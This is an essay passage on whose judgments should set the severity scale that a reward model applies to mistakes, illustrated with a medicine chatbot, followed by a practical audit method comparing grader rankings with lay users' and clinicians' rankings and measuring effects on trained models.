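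The people harmed by a mistake have the most obvious claim to set the scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests selecting the annotators most directly affected by a harm, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. It also considers giving outsiders a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably refuse. The people a text describes could claim a similar veto.

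People who can recognize a mistake have a claim to help set the scale because of what they know. Of the 16 moderators who explained their juries to Gordon and colleagues, seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, six mentioned its history of marginalization, and four mentioned that the sample comments had targeted it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that the people most affected by a harm also tend to know more about it. This is plausible for harassment but much less so for drug interactions, because a patient may fall ill without learning the cause.

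The person who asked for the output knows what it is for, which gives them a claim to decide how serious its mistakes are. A pharmacist who requests a technical summary, for example, has good reason to call jargon a minor fault. The claim is strong if only the requester bears the consequences, but weak if mistakes would affect someone else, such as a patient who takes the medicine.

Developers, hospitals and others who must answer for a mistake can reasonably insist on some limits. But they may care more about errors that lead to lawsuits or bad publicity than about equally harmful ones that nobody traces back to them. They also tend to have the final say already. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that in practice a company board may decide the written principles that guide a model.

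These claims conflict less if each group answers the question it can answer best. As with severity weights, clinicians can estimate the risk and patients can judge how much it matters. The person asking can state the purpose, and the organization responsible can publish and defend the resulting scale.

Giving raters the facts may also remove much of the disagreement. Lay users may have rated the missing interaction 2 because they didn't know what the interaction does. If they learned the risk and raised their rating to 9, all four rules in the first table would make the missing interaction the more severe mistake. Clinicians might raise their 2 for jargon after watching patients misread an answer. Developers should therefore inform the raters and ask them to rate the mistakes again before choosing a rule.

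*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a broader objection to the social choice approach. It argues that ratings are only evidence about what matters, so a developer should ask what standards suit the system's role. For a chatbot about medicines, these might be the standards of a good pharmacist, who explains interactions in plain language. This would settle the example, but somebody has to write the standards. The paper says that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good AI assistant, which brings back the problem of combining different views.

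### A practical audit

To check whose scale a grader follows, a developer can start with a sample of the policy's wrong outputs. The sample should concentrate on frequent mistakes, especially those that score above the policy's average reward, since training can make them more common. It should also include mistakes that experts consider dangerous, even if they are rare. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues can help find disputed outputs, because it tends to predict a wide range of scores for them.

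Members of each group then learn the likely consequences of each output and rank the outputs. They should also rate severity, because a ranking doesn't show how much worse one output is than another. Each output needs more than a few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* had three per post, too few to tell a real difference in standards from one person misreading the text. Asking some people to rate the same outputs twice would help separate the two.

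The next step is to compare the rankings. In this invented example, 1 is the mildest mistake:

| Mistake | Lay users | Clinicians | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled drug name | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Missing interaction | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Unreadable answer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Refusal | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The grader's rank correlation is 0.8 with lay users and −0.4 with clinicians. Ranks are safer here than the shares of opinion that Elle used, because those shares change when someone rescales the rewards. The auditor should also report how well members of each group agree with one another, since this limits how closely any grader can match them. A list of the pairs that the grader and a group rank in opposite orders is more useful than the correlation alone, which treats a dangerous reversal like any other.

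To learn how the grader affects behavior, the developer then needs to train copies of the same starting model on the same prompts, changing only the grader, and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. The developer can get a preview with less compute by having each grader pick the best of several outputs from the starting model, as Ma and colleagues did with 16 responses per question, though training may lead to different mistakes.

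People who don't know which grader produced which model should then count the remaining errors by type. A language model can help count if it played no part in the reward. Rare errors require large samples. For example, the auditor needs about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1% in the share of answers with missing interactions, at the usual 5% significance level.

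Suppose one grader leaves 20 missing interactions and 5 unreadable answers per 1,000, and another leaves 5 missing interactions and 40 unreadable answers. Patients and clinicians can then discuss whether 15 fewer missing interactions are worth 35 more unreadable answers. That is easier to judge than whether a mistake deserves a 2 or a 9.
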